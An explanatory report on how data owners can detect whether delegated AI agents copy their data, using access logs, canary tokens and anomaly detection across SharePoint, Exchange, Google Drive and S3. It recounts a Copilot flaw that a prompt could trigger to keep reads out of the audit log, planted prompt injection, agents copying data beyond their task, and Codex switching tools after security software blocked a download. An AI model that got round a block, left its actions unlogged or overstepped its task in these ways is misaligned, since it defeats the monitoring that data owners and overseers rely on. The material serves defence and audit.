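# Detecting data copied by delegated AI agents with canary tokens and access logs

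## What a delegated agent can do with the data it is given

A delegated agent is an AI agent, often running on a vendor's servers, that works for a customer using access the customer has granted. Companies use such agents to sort mail, review code and read documents. The finished work doesn't show whether the agent, its vendor or an intruder at the vendor also kept a copy of the data. To find out, the data owner, meaning the organisation or person whose data the agent may read, can examine its own access records, plant false data that sets off an alert when someone uses it, and run software that inspects outgoing data. All of these methods can miss copying, mostly because it would happen on somebody else's computer.

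Suppose a firm wants to know which of its 400 contracts renew automatically and which have unusual liability terms. It lets a vendor's agent read the folder that holds them and gets back a two-page summary. At ten pages a contract, the vendor has received about 4,000 pages. The summary could be identical whether the vendor deleted the contracts immediately or kept them all.

### From the credential to the summary

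The firm first gives the agent a credential, typically a token, which is a string of characters that the agent's software presents to the firm's file storage in place of a password. The token limits which files the agent can open, and perhaps for how long, but not what happens to a file afterwards. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, make the general point that access controls limit who can read a file but do not prevent an authorised user from leaking it.

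The agent's software then requests a file, and the storage system checks the token and sends the contents over the network. When a remote agent reads a contract, the text is transferred to a machine that the firm does not run, whereas a person can read a document without moving it. After the transfer, the firm's own systems usually record nothing more about the text.

On the vendor's server, software turns the contract into plain text. It may save the file to avoid fetching it twice, or split the text into passages and build a search index from them. The text then enters the model's context, the material a language model works from when it produces output. Four hundred contracts may not fit into one context, so an agent may process them in batches and take notes that include prices, names and end dates. Some agents also have a memory, which holds notes that carry over from one task to the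 next.

Many vendors rent the model from another company, in which case the contract text travels on to that company too. What stays there depends on which of the provider's services the vendor's programmers chose. The developer documentation of OpenAI gives an idea of how many resting places there can be:

- Logs for detecting abuse, which may contain prompts and responses, last up to 30 days by default.
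- The company's Responses interface, unless the vendor changes the setting, stores response data for at least 30 days.
- Uploaded files, search indexes and saved conversations stay until someone deletes them.
- Prompt caching, which spares the provider from repeating its computation on the same text, can leave encrypted intermediate values on a machine for up to 24 hours.
- Outside tools that the model reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data, follow the retention policies of whoever runs them.

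Other companies may also handle the data along the way. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many model hosts, notes that those hosts have their own retention policies. The cloud company DigitalOcean warns that files sent through its file interface remain on upstream infrastructure until a customer explicitly requests deletion. So a vendor, a router, a model host and a tool operator might all have handled the contracts before the summary comes back, and the firm may have signed an agreement with only one of them.

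The firm also cannot change most of these settings. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers in that state, explains in its AI guidance that when a lawyer's application reaches a model through a programming interface, the application provider, not the lawyer, controls the model's retention setting. Microsoft sensibly tells customers who use agents in Copilot to check the agents' own privacy statements, but customers have no way to observe whether the agents follow them.

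### What an agent-to-agent protocol keeps private

In the simplest arrangement, an employee of the firm assigns the work through the vendor's website. If the firm's own software agent delegates the work instead, the two agents need a common protocol. Agent2Agent (A2A) is the best-known attempt at one. Google published it in April 2025, and since August 2026 it has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the protocol to four objects. An agent card is a file that describes an agent's identity, skills, address and login requirements. A message carries text, files or structured data. A task is the unit of work, with an identifier and a state such as "working" or "completed", and an artifact is whatever the task produced.

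For the contract folder, the exchange would go roughly like this. The firm's agent fetches the vendor's agent card, then sends a message with the instructions and a link to the folder. It receives a task identifier, tracks the task's state from submitted to working to completed, and collects the artifact, the two-page summary.

The vendor's agent does not have to disclose anything else. As Ghumare explains, the design treats that agent as opaque, so the client does not get its tools, memory, model or plan, and whatever the agent calls inside its own process falls outside the protocol. This opacity was deliberate from early on. A 2025 version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists among its aims that agents should cooperate "without needing access to each other's internal state, memory, or tools". The design makes sense because companies regard their prompts and tools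 as trade secrets, and because two teams can connect their agents far more easily if neither has to understand how the other's works.

Even a complete record of the A2A traffic does not show the data owner whether the vendor's agent saved a contract to memory or sent it to a subcontractor. Customers of any hosted service have the same limited view. A vendor could publish its internal records, but A2A does not require it to.

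The vendor's agent can receive more than the folder. IBM's instructions for connecting outside A2A agents to its Orchestrate product include a setting for whether to send them the conversation history, which could contain remarks about the contracts that aren't in the contracts themselves. Google's A2A specification also lets a remote agent pause mid-task to ask for further credentials. In some set-ups the client sends these in a message, which gives the vendor access to another of the firm's systems.

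### Read, kept and used

Three separate events can befall a contract once the agent has access to it, and different parties are in a position to observe each.

| Event | In the contract case | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The storage system sends the contract to the agent | The firm, through its access log, and the vendor |
| Kept | The contract, or extracts from it, remains somewhere after the task has ended | Whoever holds the copy, and the vendor if the copy sits on systems it monitors; ordinarily not the firm |
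| Used | Someone acts on the copy, for instance a competitor who undercuts a price in it | Whoever acts on it; the firm only if the act touches something it watches, or if the text turns up in public |

An agent can read all 400 contracts and keep none, so a log full of reads is not evidence of theft. Nor is a year with no sign of use evidence of deletion, because a copy can sit untouched in a forgotten backup for years. Raz and colleagues write that an organisation that already suspects exposure often cannot determine whether a particular document went to a particular AI service.

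The vendor is better placed, but only for the systems it runs and only if it checks them. Even a careful record of access may be kept too far up the supply chain to help the firm with the contracts. For example, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a tamper-proof log of every time a reviewer reads a retained conversation, and eligible organisations can add their own audit logs. If the vendor is Anthropic's customer, any such logs go to the vendor, and the firm has to ask the vendor for them.

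An intruder may copy data without anyone else noticing. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos found breaches at three AI providers by planting false credentials in two million prompts. None of the three providers had known of its breach, according to Cornelißen's *Dragos* (2026).

### Unauthorised copies and who might hold them

A remote agent must receive data to read it, so finding a contract on the vendor's server while the agent is working does not prove that anything improper happened. An unauthorised copy is data that someone keeps or passes on beyond what the delegated task needed and allowed. This definition includes extracts, so a table of 400 prices in the agent's memory is a copy of the data even if nobody saved a file.

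The terms the firm accepted settle many borderline cases. For example, a vendor doesn't need a 30-day abuse log to produce a summary, but a firm that accepts terms containing one has allowed it. Keeping a log entry is then authorised for 30 days and no longer. If the vendor had promised to keep nothing, the same entry would be unauthorised as soon as the work was done.

Under zero data retention, a vendor promises not to store a customer's prompts and responses after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines it in almost those words, with an exception for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenRouter defines it a little more loosely, as no "routine storage", with a similar exception. According to OpenAI's documentation, uploaded files, search indexes and saved conversations are not eligible, so they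 can persist even when a customer has the setting switched on. A model provider's promise also doesn't cover a second copy that a vendor using its model keeps in its own database.

Some of the strongest models don't come with a promise not to retain data by default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum of 30 days' retention for Claude Fable 5.2 and several related models, on every platform that offers them, because some forms of misuse become visible only across many requests. Eligible customers can obtain a temporary exemption, and certain products built on Claude may pass it on to their own business customers. Two vendors selling similar contract-reading agents could therefore leave different copies of the firm's data behind, and the firm would have to ask to find out.

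A vendor's retention policy is probably the most common way it ends up with a copy, and the firm has often authorised this. Retention becomes unauthorised when the vendor keeps the contracts beyond its own retention limits, or keeps them to use for a purpose the firm never agreed to. A subcontractor can do the same, under terms the firm has never seen.

The agent itself may go beyond its task. It might save whole contracts to memory because they could be useful later, or send passages to an outside tool that it didn't need for the summary. This can happen without anyone at the vendor intending it. For example, one of the 400 contracts could contain hidden text that the model treats as an instruction. Raz and colleagues cite earlier work in which planted prompts like this led AI applications to leak their users' data.

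Finally, an intruder can take a copy from any of these parties. Systems that relay prompts are an obvious target because many customers' text passes through them. Microsoft (2026) reported intrusions into such infrastructure, including the compromise of a LiteLLM gateway, software that companies commonly place between their applications and the model providers. An intruder there would not need to access the firm's folder to copy its data.

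### The means of detection

An access log records who opened, queried, changed or downloaded what in a system, and when. The firm's file storage would normally produce one for the contract folder. That log is the firm's best evidence of what the agent read, but it covers only the firm's side of the transfer.

A honeytoken is planted false data that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so its use is a sign of trouble. A typical example is a password that opens nothing real. Raz and colleagues credit the idea to the security researcher Lance Spitzner, and later researchers extended it to whole files.

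A canary token is a honeytoken that sends an alert when someone opens it, looks it up or uses it. This alert, or alarm, includes whatever time, address and identifier the token recorded. A decoy document is a believable false file that carries a canary token, such as a contract with an invented supplier placed among 400 real contracts.

A decoy is harder to use in the contract folder, because the firm has told the agent to read everything in it, and an honest agent will open the decoy too. Two variants suit data that the agent is allowed to read. A seeded record is a false entry, such as an invented customer, placed among the real ones, and the firm watches for anyone contacting that customer. A marked copy is a version of the real data with slight alterations unique to one recipient, so that if the text leaks, the alterations show whose copy it was.

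Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects data in transit and blocks or reports transfers that break a rule. Firms commonly use it to stop employees from sending out customer lists or pasting source code into chatbots. In the contract case, the firm approved the transfer, and a rule that kept the contracts from reaching the vendor would also stop the agent from doing its work.

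## Why access logs record a read but not a copy

The firm with 400 contracts can use its file storage's access log to see which ones the vendor's agent opened, but not which ones the vendor copied. The main reason is the way computers read files, which no setting can change. Another reason is that Microsoft, Google and Amazon each leave some events out of their logs, though a customer can fill a few of those gaps by changing settings.

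### Viewing and copying begin with the same calls

To show a contract on screen, a program asks the operating system to open the file and then to read it, usually a portion at a time. These requests are called system calls. The system puts each portion into the program's memory. A program that copies the contract makes the same open and read calls, and differs only in that it then writes the contents somewhere else, such as a second file or a network connection. A Windows driver developer wrote in the forum thread *anti encryption filter* that "taking a copy is just a few reads and writes".

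In principle, an operating system could match a program's reads with its later writes. Another thread, *Detecting difference between file copy and file search*, discusses whether a driver could tell a copy from a search, in which a program reads through files looking for a word. One participant suggested checking whether a new file has the same size and hash (a short fingerprint computed from the contents) as the original. The reply was that for a single file "there really isn't any way to know", though a run of many files might show a pattern. The hash test also fails if the program changes the file's format, as an agent does when it converts a contract to plain text.

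Since version 22H2, Windows 11 has had a way to mark reads and writes as parts of a copy, mainly so that antivirus software can avoid scanning the same contents twice. The mark covers copies made through the system's own copy routine, but many copies are made in other ways. User research at Microsoft (2026) found that people commonly copy a file by opening it in an application and using "Save As". At the operating-system level, this looks like someone viewing one document and later saving another.

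The logs that administrators normally use contain less detail than a driver could collect. On Linux, an administrator can set a watch on a file to record when a program opens it for reading. The manual page *auditctl(8)* explains that these watches leave out the read and write calls themselves, which "would overwhelm the logs", and check instead which permissions the program requested when it opened the file. A record therefore shows that a program opened the contract for reading, but not whether it read all ten pages or none. The equivalent Windows record, event 4663, gives the account, the file, the type of access and the program's name, but like the Linux record it doesn't include a destination for any copy.

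A remote agent writes to disk on the vendor's computer, so only a log kept there could record the write.

An access log can still rule out copying, which is probably its most useful function for a data owner. Nobody can copy a contract from the folder without reading it, so if the log is complete and shows that the agent opened 390 of the 400 contracts, the agent didn't copy the other ten from there.

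### SharePoint and OneDrive

SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's services for shared and personal files, both write to the Microsoft 365 audit log. According to Microsoft's *Audit log activities*, a FileAccessed event means that a user or system account accessed a file. After one such event, the service doesn't log another for the same user and file for five minutes. If the same person keeps accessing the file, the service replaces further FileAccessed events with FileAccessedExtended events, which can cover up to three hours. An investigator can therefore use the log to check whether an agent opened a contract, but can't reliably count how many times it did.

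A FileDownloaded event means that a user "downloads a document from a site". The event doesn't prove that the user kept a copy, because a program has to fetch a file before it can display it, and the log can't show what the program did with the contents afterwards. In December 2023, DWahry asked on a Microsoft forum about a FileDownloaded record for a user who swore they had never downloaded the file. The support agent who replied could find only a basic description of the FileAccessed event and couldn't say what else might trigger either event.

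Web browsers also add records, because many of them prefetch content, requesting it before the user asks for it so that it appears faster. *What level of M365/EntraID/Azure auditing is needed to unequivocally determine user activity* (Goodwin, 2024) describes an investigation that found many FileAccessed events, and many related FilePreviewed events, for a user who should not have had access to the files. Further investigation showed that prefetching and page loading had produced the events and that the user had never opened the files. Microsoft acknowledges in its documentation that this happens. Both events indicate that a call from the user led to a read of the file or its thumbnail image, but which of the two is logged doesn't reliably show what the user intended.

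A FileAccessed event doesn't prove that anyone looked at a contract, and someone may have saved a copy even if the log has no FileDownloaded event. Microsoft's definitions also don't specify which event is logged when an outside agent fetches a file through an API. The firm can find out by having the agent read one harmless file and checking the log.

### Exchange Online

Exchange records access to mail as a MailItemsAccessed event. Microsoft includes this event in standard auditing and turns it on by default for users with an Office 365 or Microsoft 365 E3 or E5 licence. It covers all the usual ways of reading a mailbox, including POP, IMAP and REST. Microsoft says the event is meant to help investigators show that an intruder did not reach a particular message, so that a hospital, for example, can avoid reporting a breach of patient data that never occurred. Exchange therefore records an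 access even when nothing indicates that anyone read the message.

The event comes in two forms. A bind record covers access to individual messages and lists each one by its internet message ID. Exchange combines bind operations that occur within two minutes into one record and drops repeats of the same operation within an hour, unless something such as the IP address or the session has changed. A sync record covers mail that a desktop version of Outlook downloads to a computer. Because one sync can involve a huge number of messages, Exchange logs only the folder, and Microsoft tells investigators to assume that every message in it is compromised.

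A sync record is stronger evidence of a copy than most events in this section, because a desktop client normally keeps the mail it downloads. Anyone with that computer can then read the mail offline, where Exchange can't audit what they do. But Exchange writes sync records only for desktop Outlook. An AI agent that downloads a whole mailbox through the REST interface would leave bind records at most, much like an agent that opens messages one at a time and discards each one.

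Exchange has also limited how much it logs. According to Microsoft's *Investigate compromised email accounts using Purview Audit (Premium)*, once a mailbox generated more than 1,000 MailItemsAccessed records in under 24 hours, Exchange stopped creating them for that mailbox for the next 24 hours. The limit applied only to bind records and affected fewer than 1% of mailboxes. Microsoft's newer guidance doesn't mention the limit, but that doesn't show it was removed, and NVISO's *What Did the Attacker Read?* (2025) still listed checking for throttling as a preliminary step for investigators. If Exchange always combined a single agent's reads into one record every two minutes, the agent would generate at most 720 records a day. Several programs reading the same mailbox at once could exceed the limit, which would leave a gap in the log when reading was heaviest.

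### Google Drive

A Download event in Google Drive's logs doesn't always mean that someone deliberately downloaded a file. According to Google's *Drive log events*, Drive also logs a Download when someone previews a file in the mobile app, or previews a PDF or another file that Google's own applications can't open directly. When Drive for desktop synchronises a file to a computer, Drive logs both a Download and an "Item content synced" event. An "Item content prefetched" event means that a Google application retrieved data without immediately showing it to the user, as can happen with the files next to one that somebody is previewing.

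Some downloads don't produce a Download event in Drive's log. Google says these include exports through its Takeout service, which has its own log, and downloads to a browser's offline cache. Drive logs a Download if an employee emails a contract from within Google Docs, but not if the employee attaches the same contract from Gmail, even though a copy leaves the folder both times.

An outside agent would normally read files through the Drive programming interface rather than by any of these routes. Google logs those reads only as "Item content accessed", not as a View or a Download, so an administrator who searches for downloads will miss them. Until May 2024, administrators couldn't see downloads that programs made through Google's interfaces in the Drive log events, as Google acknowledged in *Introducing audit logs for these API-based actions* (2024).

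The newer record can include the application's name and identifier and the method it called, such as `drive.files.export`, which converts a Google document to another format and returns the result. For the contract folder, the record could show that the vendor's application requested a particular contract at a particular time. Google's systems have no information about what the application did with the response.

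### Amazon S3 and a database

Amazon S3 is a storage service that many companies use to keep large collections of files, called objects, in containers called buckets. Programs fetch an object with a GetObject call, and CloudTrail, the audit service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), can record each of these calls.

According to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, CloudTrail automatically logs actions on whole S3 buckets, such as creating or deleting one, but not requests for the objects inside. AWS classes those requests as data events, which a customer has to turn on and pay for. If the firm had kept its contracts in S3 with the default settings, CloudTrail would have no record that the agent read any of them. Turning on data events later doesn't create records of earlier reads.

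Logging is cheap for a folder like this one. AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2* lists the price as $0.10 per 100,000 events, so recording 400 reads costs well under a cent. Companies with busy buckets have more reason to hesitate, since a billion reads would cost $1,000 before storage. AWS lets them restrict logging to particular buckets or folders, and the folders that a delegated agent can read are an obvious place to start.

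S3 also has a separate server access log, with a field that the other services' logs mostly lack. AWS's *Amazon S3 server access log format* shows both the size of the object and the number of bytes S3 sent for each request. In one example, S3 sent 2,662,992 bytes of a 3,462,992-byte object, or about 77%. From these numbers, the firm could tell whether the agent fetched a whole contract or only part of it. CloudTrail may also include the number of bytes for GetObject. Byte counts are good evidence of transfer, but what the volume of transfers can suggest about copying is a separate question.

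Server access logs may be incomplete. According to *Logging requests with server access logging*, AWS rarely loses records, but it delivers them on a best-effort basis and doesn't intend them as a complete accounting of all requests. To argue that the agent never accessed a certain contract, a firm would do better to rely on CloudTrail.

CloudTrail also leaves out activity on individual items in tables in DynamoDB, an AWS database, by default, because AWS treats this activity as data events. The examples AWS gives are PutItem, DeleteItem and UpdateItem, all of which change data. To detect copying, a data owner needs the calls that read data, such as GetItem, Query and Scan, and should confirm that the log includes them. A customer table is easier to copy than a folder because one Query can return many customers' records. The program makes the same request to the database whether it shows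 those records on a page or saves them to a file.

### Copies with an event of their own

All three file services do have an event for copying. It covers copies that the service itself makes on a user's instruction.

- SharePoint logs FileCopied when a user copies a document from a site, for instance to another folder on it.
- Google Drive logs Create and Copy events for the new file and a Source Copy event for the original.
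- Amazon S3 has a call named CopyObject, which duplicates an object without sending it to the requester. In the server access log it produces two records, and the one for the original has the operation name REST.COPY.OBJECT_GET.

These events can catch a careless or hurried thief. If a user outside the firm copies a contract into their own Google Drive, the firm receives a Source Copy event with a copy type of "External", which Google recommends looking for. The firm doesn't receive the Create and Copy events, because the new file belongs to the outside user. For AWS, Rulehound lists an experimental rule for detecting CopyObject calls to a bucket in another company's account.

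But a reader can get the same result without the service's copy function, CopyObject. For example, the vendor's agent can fetch a contract from the firm's S3 bucket with GetObject and then upload it to the vendor's own bucket with PutObject. AWS sends the log of each request to whoever made it and to the owner of the bucket concerned. The vendor can therefore see both steps, while the firm sees only a GetObject, just as it would if the agent had read the contract and discarded it.

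An honest agent fetches files in the same way as a dishonest one. If a firm finds no copy events in its access logs, it can conclude that nobody used the copy button, but it learns almost nothing about what the vendor kept.

### Whose name is on the read

Even a complete list of reads is hard to use if the agent's reads look like someone else's. This happens easily because a delegated agent often works through an employee's account. Once the employee clicks a button to connect the agent, it can open what the employee can open.

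Google's log shows when an application has acted for an employee, provided that the administrator knows which fields to check. When an application uses domain-wide delegation, a permission that lets it act on behalf of users across an organisation, the Actor field contains the employee's email address. The Impersonation field is set to True, and the App name and App ID fields identify the application. If an agent opened 400 contracts in one afternoon, an administrator who read only the Actor field would conclude that the employee had opened them.

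When an application has its own organisation-wide permission in SharePoint, the log may give the user as app@sharepoint, a name that many applications share. According to Microsoft's documentation, this name often appears on FileAccessed events because an automated process opens files to apply retention policies. A firm's list of reads can therefore mix those by a vendor's agent with those by the retention process, under the same event name and user name. The ApplicationDisplayName field may help to separate them.

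AWS lets a customer create a role, a set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily, and CloudTrail records which role made each request. If the firm creates a role that only the contract agent uses, it can later list everything that role read. The vendor's software could also attach a task number to every read, because S3 ignores any part of a request's address that begins with `x-` but keeps it in the server access log. This label would help with bookkeeping more than with detection, since a dishonest vendor could write anything in it.

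Giving each delegated agent its own account or role is the easiest improvement for most data owners, but it has to happen before the work starts. Once an employee and an agent have shared an account for a month, the firm may have only IP addresses and session identifiers to tell their activity apart. Even with a dedicated account, the log shows only which credential someone used, so an intruder who steals the agent's credential from the vendor will appear as the agent.

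Assistants built into an office suite leave another kind of record. When Microsoft 365 Copilot reads a file for a user, the log contains a CopilotInteraction record and no FileAccessed event, so a search for FileAccessed alone will miss the read. Microsoft has two more record types for other companies' AI applications: ConnectedAIAppInteraction for those an organisation has deployed and registered, and AIAppInteraction for those it hasn't. Standard auditing covers Microsoft's own assistants, but Microsoft charges by volume for records of other companies' applications and keeps them for 180 days, so a firm that isn't paying for them may not have these records for an outside agent. Google Drive's logs also have a gap, because Drive logs "Item content accessed" for Google's Gemini assistant only when Gemini uses content from outside the file that the user has open in Drive on the web.

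### The Copilot audit gap of 2025

For part of 2025, and possibly for much longer, Microsoft 365 Copilot could read a file without the audit log recording that it had done so. Zack Korman described the problem in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. Normally, when a user asks Copilot to summarise a document, the log entry lists that document. On 4 July 2025 Korman noticed that it sometimes didn't. Further tests showed that a user could cause the omission on demand, and still get the summary, by asking Copilot not to include a link to the file.

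Pistachio was building a product that used the audit log, and Korman found the flaw by accident while trying to generate ordinary entries to test it. This suggests that other users had triggered the flaw by accident too. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had found and reported it about a year earlier, according to an update to Korman's article.

The flaw removed evidence that files had been read. It didn't let anyone open files that were off limits to them, because Copilot can reach only what the signed-in user can reach. But an employee about to join a competitor could have had Copilot summarise one contract after another, and a later search of the log would have suggested that nobody had opened them. heise's *AI assistant* said in its headline that Copilot had "falsified" access logs, which is a little strong for an omission, but the effect on an investigation could be much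 the same.

Microsoft's response is known mainly from Korman's account. Korman reported the problem to the Microsoft Security Response Center, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, though the report's official status was still "reproducing". On 2 August Microsoft told Korman it would release a full fix on 17 August. It rated the flaw "important" but declined to give it a CVE number, which companies use to look up known vulnerabilities, saying that customers didn't have to install anything and that the flaw fell short of "critical". On a call on 14 August Microsoft said it had no plans to tell customers.

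The fix appears to work. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports a repeat of the test a few days after the release, in which Copilot was told to summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference. The audit record included the files Copilot had consulted. This was the right prompt to try, but one test can't show that every version of the problem has gone.

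Microsoft's decision not to notify customers is hard to defend. The fix did not correct older records, so an organisation that used Copilot before 18 August 2025 may have a log that omits files Copilot read, and many won't know. If the firm with the contracts were one of them, it could no longer conclude that a contract went unread during that period because the log shows no reads.

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, had a related failure soon afterwards. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, the tool didn't log certain administrative actions, including changes to how an agent is shared and how its users log in. Microsoft corrected this by 5 October, but in March 2026 two of the four event types Datadog had reported were again not being logged consistently. These events don't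 record reads, but someone who can share an agent with an outsider without leaving a log entry may also be giving that outsider access to the files it can read.

### What each log supports

The table assumes that the data owner has turned on the relevant log and that it works properly. "Kept" means that the reader still has the contents after the task ends.

| Log and event | Opened | Transferred | Kept |
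|---|---|---|---|
| Linux file watch | Yes, a program opened the file for reading | No | No |
| SharePoint and OneDrive: FileAccessed, FilePreviewed | Yes, though perhaps by a browser or an automated process | Probably, but perhaps only a thumbnail | No |
| SharePoint and OneDrive: FileDownloaded | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exchange Online: MailItemsAccessed, bind | Yes, for each message listed | Probably | No |
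| Exchange Online: MailItemsAccessed, sync | For the folder as a whole | Yes, assume the whole folder | Likely at first, since Outlook saves mail locally; later deletion leaves no trace |
| Google Drive: Download | Yes, though perhaps only as a preview | Yes | No, unless an "Item content synced" event shows a copy on a device |
| Google Drive: Item content accessed | Yes, by a named application | Probably | No |
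| Amazon S3: GetObject in CloudTrail | Yes, by a named user or role | Yes, sometimes with the number of bytes | No |
| Amazon S3: server access log | Yes, but some records may be missing | Yes, with the number of bytes | No |
| DynamoDB: data events for reads | Yes, a program requested the data | Probably | No |
| Microsoft 365: CopilotInteraction | Yes, but possibly incomplete before 18 August 2025 | To Copilot | No |
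| FileCopied, Source Copy, CopyObject | Yes | Within the service, possibly to another organisation's account | Yes, for the copy the service made; no for any other |

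## What the pattern of reads can and cannot reveal

An access log can't show whether the vendor kept any particular contract. If the log is complete, it does set an upper bound on how much the agent can have copied from the folder. The firm may also find reading that looks wrong for the task, but that is a much less dependable conclusion than the upper bound.

### The most an agent can have copied

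Suppose the vendor tells the firm in November that an intruder got into the vendor's servers. The agent's credential could open a shared drive of 12,000 files, including the 400 contracts. If the firm knew only the agent's permissions, it would have to treat all 12,000 files as exposed. If a complete log shows that the drive sent the agent 390 contracts and nothing else, the firm can limit its response to those 390. It can check which of them contain bank details and write only to those suppliers.

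A more detailed log gives a tighter bound. Salesforce, which hosts customer records for other companies, offers several kinds of log. It tells investigators that when a program takes data through its API, only the real-time event stream lists the records and fields involved. Another log gives the text of each query. The query `SELECT FIELDS(ALL) FROM Contact LIMIT 200` shows that a program asked for every field of up to 200 contacts, but not which ones, so an investigator may have to treat the whole table as exposed.

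The bound will be too low if the agent received contract text in some way that the log doesn't show:

- Some events may be missing, as they were for Copilot in 2025, or may have expired. Salesforce stores real-time events for up to six months, and only for customers who have bought its monitoring add-on and switched storage on. If the intrusion that the vendor reports in November began in March, the earliest reads are gone.
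- A search can return a few lines of a contract that the agent never opens. If the log records only the search, the firm would have to repeat it to find out which contracts appeared in the results.
- The vendor may still hold contracts from an earlier job, in a cache or a search index, and the agent can work from those without contacting the firm's storage. The firm should therefore count from the first day the vendor had access, not from the start of the latest task.
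- The agent may have a second credential, for example to a mailbox where suppliers sent their contracts as attachments. The folder's log doesn't cover those reads.

An investigator can also overlook events that are in the log. In a fictional case that Salesforce uses to teach log analysis, an intruder makes one request to change 593 contact records, but the client program splits it into three, each with its own identifier. Anyone who searched for a single identifier would find at most 200 of the changes. A large read could be split in the same way.

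### Query logs in the Drift thefts

In August 2025, thieves took data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. They used stolen access tokens for Drift, a website chatbot from the company Salesloft that the victims had connected to Salesforce, so their queries arrived under the chatbot's credential. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a timeline that it had reconstructed from its logs (times are in UTC):

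- On 12 August at 22:14, the thieves logged in and asked for a list of every type of record in the account.
- On 13 August they requested the structure of the table of support cases, then ran a broad query on it.
- On 14 August they counted the accounts, contacts and users, and looked up how many API requests Salesforce would allow.
- On 16 August they counted the support cases.
- On 17 August they logged in from a new address, counted the cases again and started a bulk export, which ran from 11:11:56 to 11:15:18. They deleted the export job 24 seconds later.

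The thieves deleted the export job, which removed the main evidence, but Cloudflare could still reconstruct the export from the remaining logs. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that the thieves' deletions did not affect the logs. Cloudflare concluded that the thieves had taken the text of its support cases but not the attached files. It treated everything in the export as compromised, so it did not need to know which cases the thieves had looked at. It searched the text for secrets, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all.

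The Drift thefts also show that one system's logs can't bound what a thief read if the thief holds a credential for a second system. The advisory by Larsen and colleagues, published on 26 August, repeated Salesloft's view that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. An update two days later reported that the thieves had also obtained tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesforce logs alone would not have shown those reads.

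The logs were less useful as a warning. Listing the tables, counting the rows and exporting everything from an unfamiliar address looks damning in hindsight, but Cloudflare began responding only when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it on 23 August, six days after the export had finished.

### Scoring departures from a baseline

Anomaly detection software is meant to detect such behaviour sooner. It builds a baseline of an account's normal activity from past logs, then scores how far new activity departs from it. Typical warning signs are reads far beyond what the task needs, files opened in sequence, activity at unusual hours and bulk exports.

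The simplest score is the z-score, which is today's total minus the average of the account's past totals, divided by their standard deviation. Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis* gives the example of an invented employee, Emma Martin, whose account normally processes about 99 rows a day with a standard deviation of 36.44. On 2 March it processes 4,151 rows, which gives a z-score of about 111. The account also makes 11 requests in under a minute, switches from lists of Martin's own contacts to lists of all contacts, and opens support cases for the first time. The software can weight these four signals and add them up, so that an analyst sees one serious alert instead of four.

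Real cases are rarely this clear. Data use rises at the end of a quarter, for example, and an account with little history has no reliable average. Salesforce's sample code also gives a z-score of zero to any account whose past totals have never varied, so that test would miss such an account no matter how much it read.

Volume alone also misses someone who takes one valuable document. Google has used a detector called Facade since 2018 that looks instead at whether a person and a document belong together. As Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Facade*, explain, it describes employees by the people they work with, and documents by the people who have opened them before. It learns from a year of ordinary accesses, which it contrasts with false ones made by pairing one employee's profile with a document that another employee opened. In the ideal case, it ends up ranking accesses by a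 ratio known as lift:

lift = P(document, employee) / (P(document) × P(employee))

The ratio divides how often this kind of employee opens this kind of document by how often that would happen if the two were unrelated. A low ratio means the access is suspicious. Facade therefore doesn't flag an access merely because few people read the document, as long as the reader works with the people who normally do.

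### Why honest agents look suspicious

For the contract task, an honest agent would probably show every warning sign listed above. It reads the whole folder, perhaps in alphabetical order at three in the morning, and fetches in minutes what would take a lawyer weeks to read. Some employees also have jobs that involve suspicious-looking reads. *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that investigate security incidents, includes a compliance analyst whose ordinary bulk reads can resemble theft. But bulk reading is routine for most retrieval agents and unusual for most employees.

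Agents that query databases also explore them before extracting data, much as the Drift thieves did. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3 model on 22 tasks that each required combining data from two databases, with two attempts at each task. The model made an average of 12.7 queries per attempt. About seven of its actions per attempt explored tables or columns, and only about one tried to answer the whole question. A rule that flagged anyone who listed the tables and sampled their contents before a large query would have caught the thieves, but it would also flag this model's legitimate work.

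Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) reports the same problem on customers' Windows computers, where AI coding agents set off rules that the security company had written to detect intruders. In one case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download an ordinary Python installer with a tool that attackers often misuse. When the security software blocked the attempt, Codex switched to another such tool, as a human intruder would.

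Facade can't be applied directly to agents. It relies on meetings, code reviews and reporting lines, which an agent doesn't have, and Kantchelian and colleagues leave open how to describe an agent. They also acknowledge that Facade can't detect an employee stealing sensitive files directly relevant to their own work. Much the same limit applies to a delegated agent that copies the contracts it was asked to read.

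A better approach is to give each agent its own baseline. Salesforce does this for agents on its Agentforce platform, according to *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, notes on a talk its security staff gave in March 2026. The system compares each session with the history of the user, the agent and the customer organisation, using measures such as the share of available data the agent reads and how rarely agents access particular fields. The speakers said that an agent's logic is more constrained than a person's behaviour, which reduces false alarms. Query complexity failed as a measure because agents write their own queries, so it reflected the agent's design.

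The system produces fewer than 30 alerts a day from about 1.8 million prompts. That is a manageable number, but the notes give no error rates, so the system could be missing a great deal. The notes also warn of noise during an agent's first 14 days. An agent on the contract task might finish in one afternoon, before it had a baseline.

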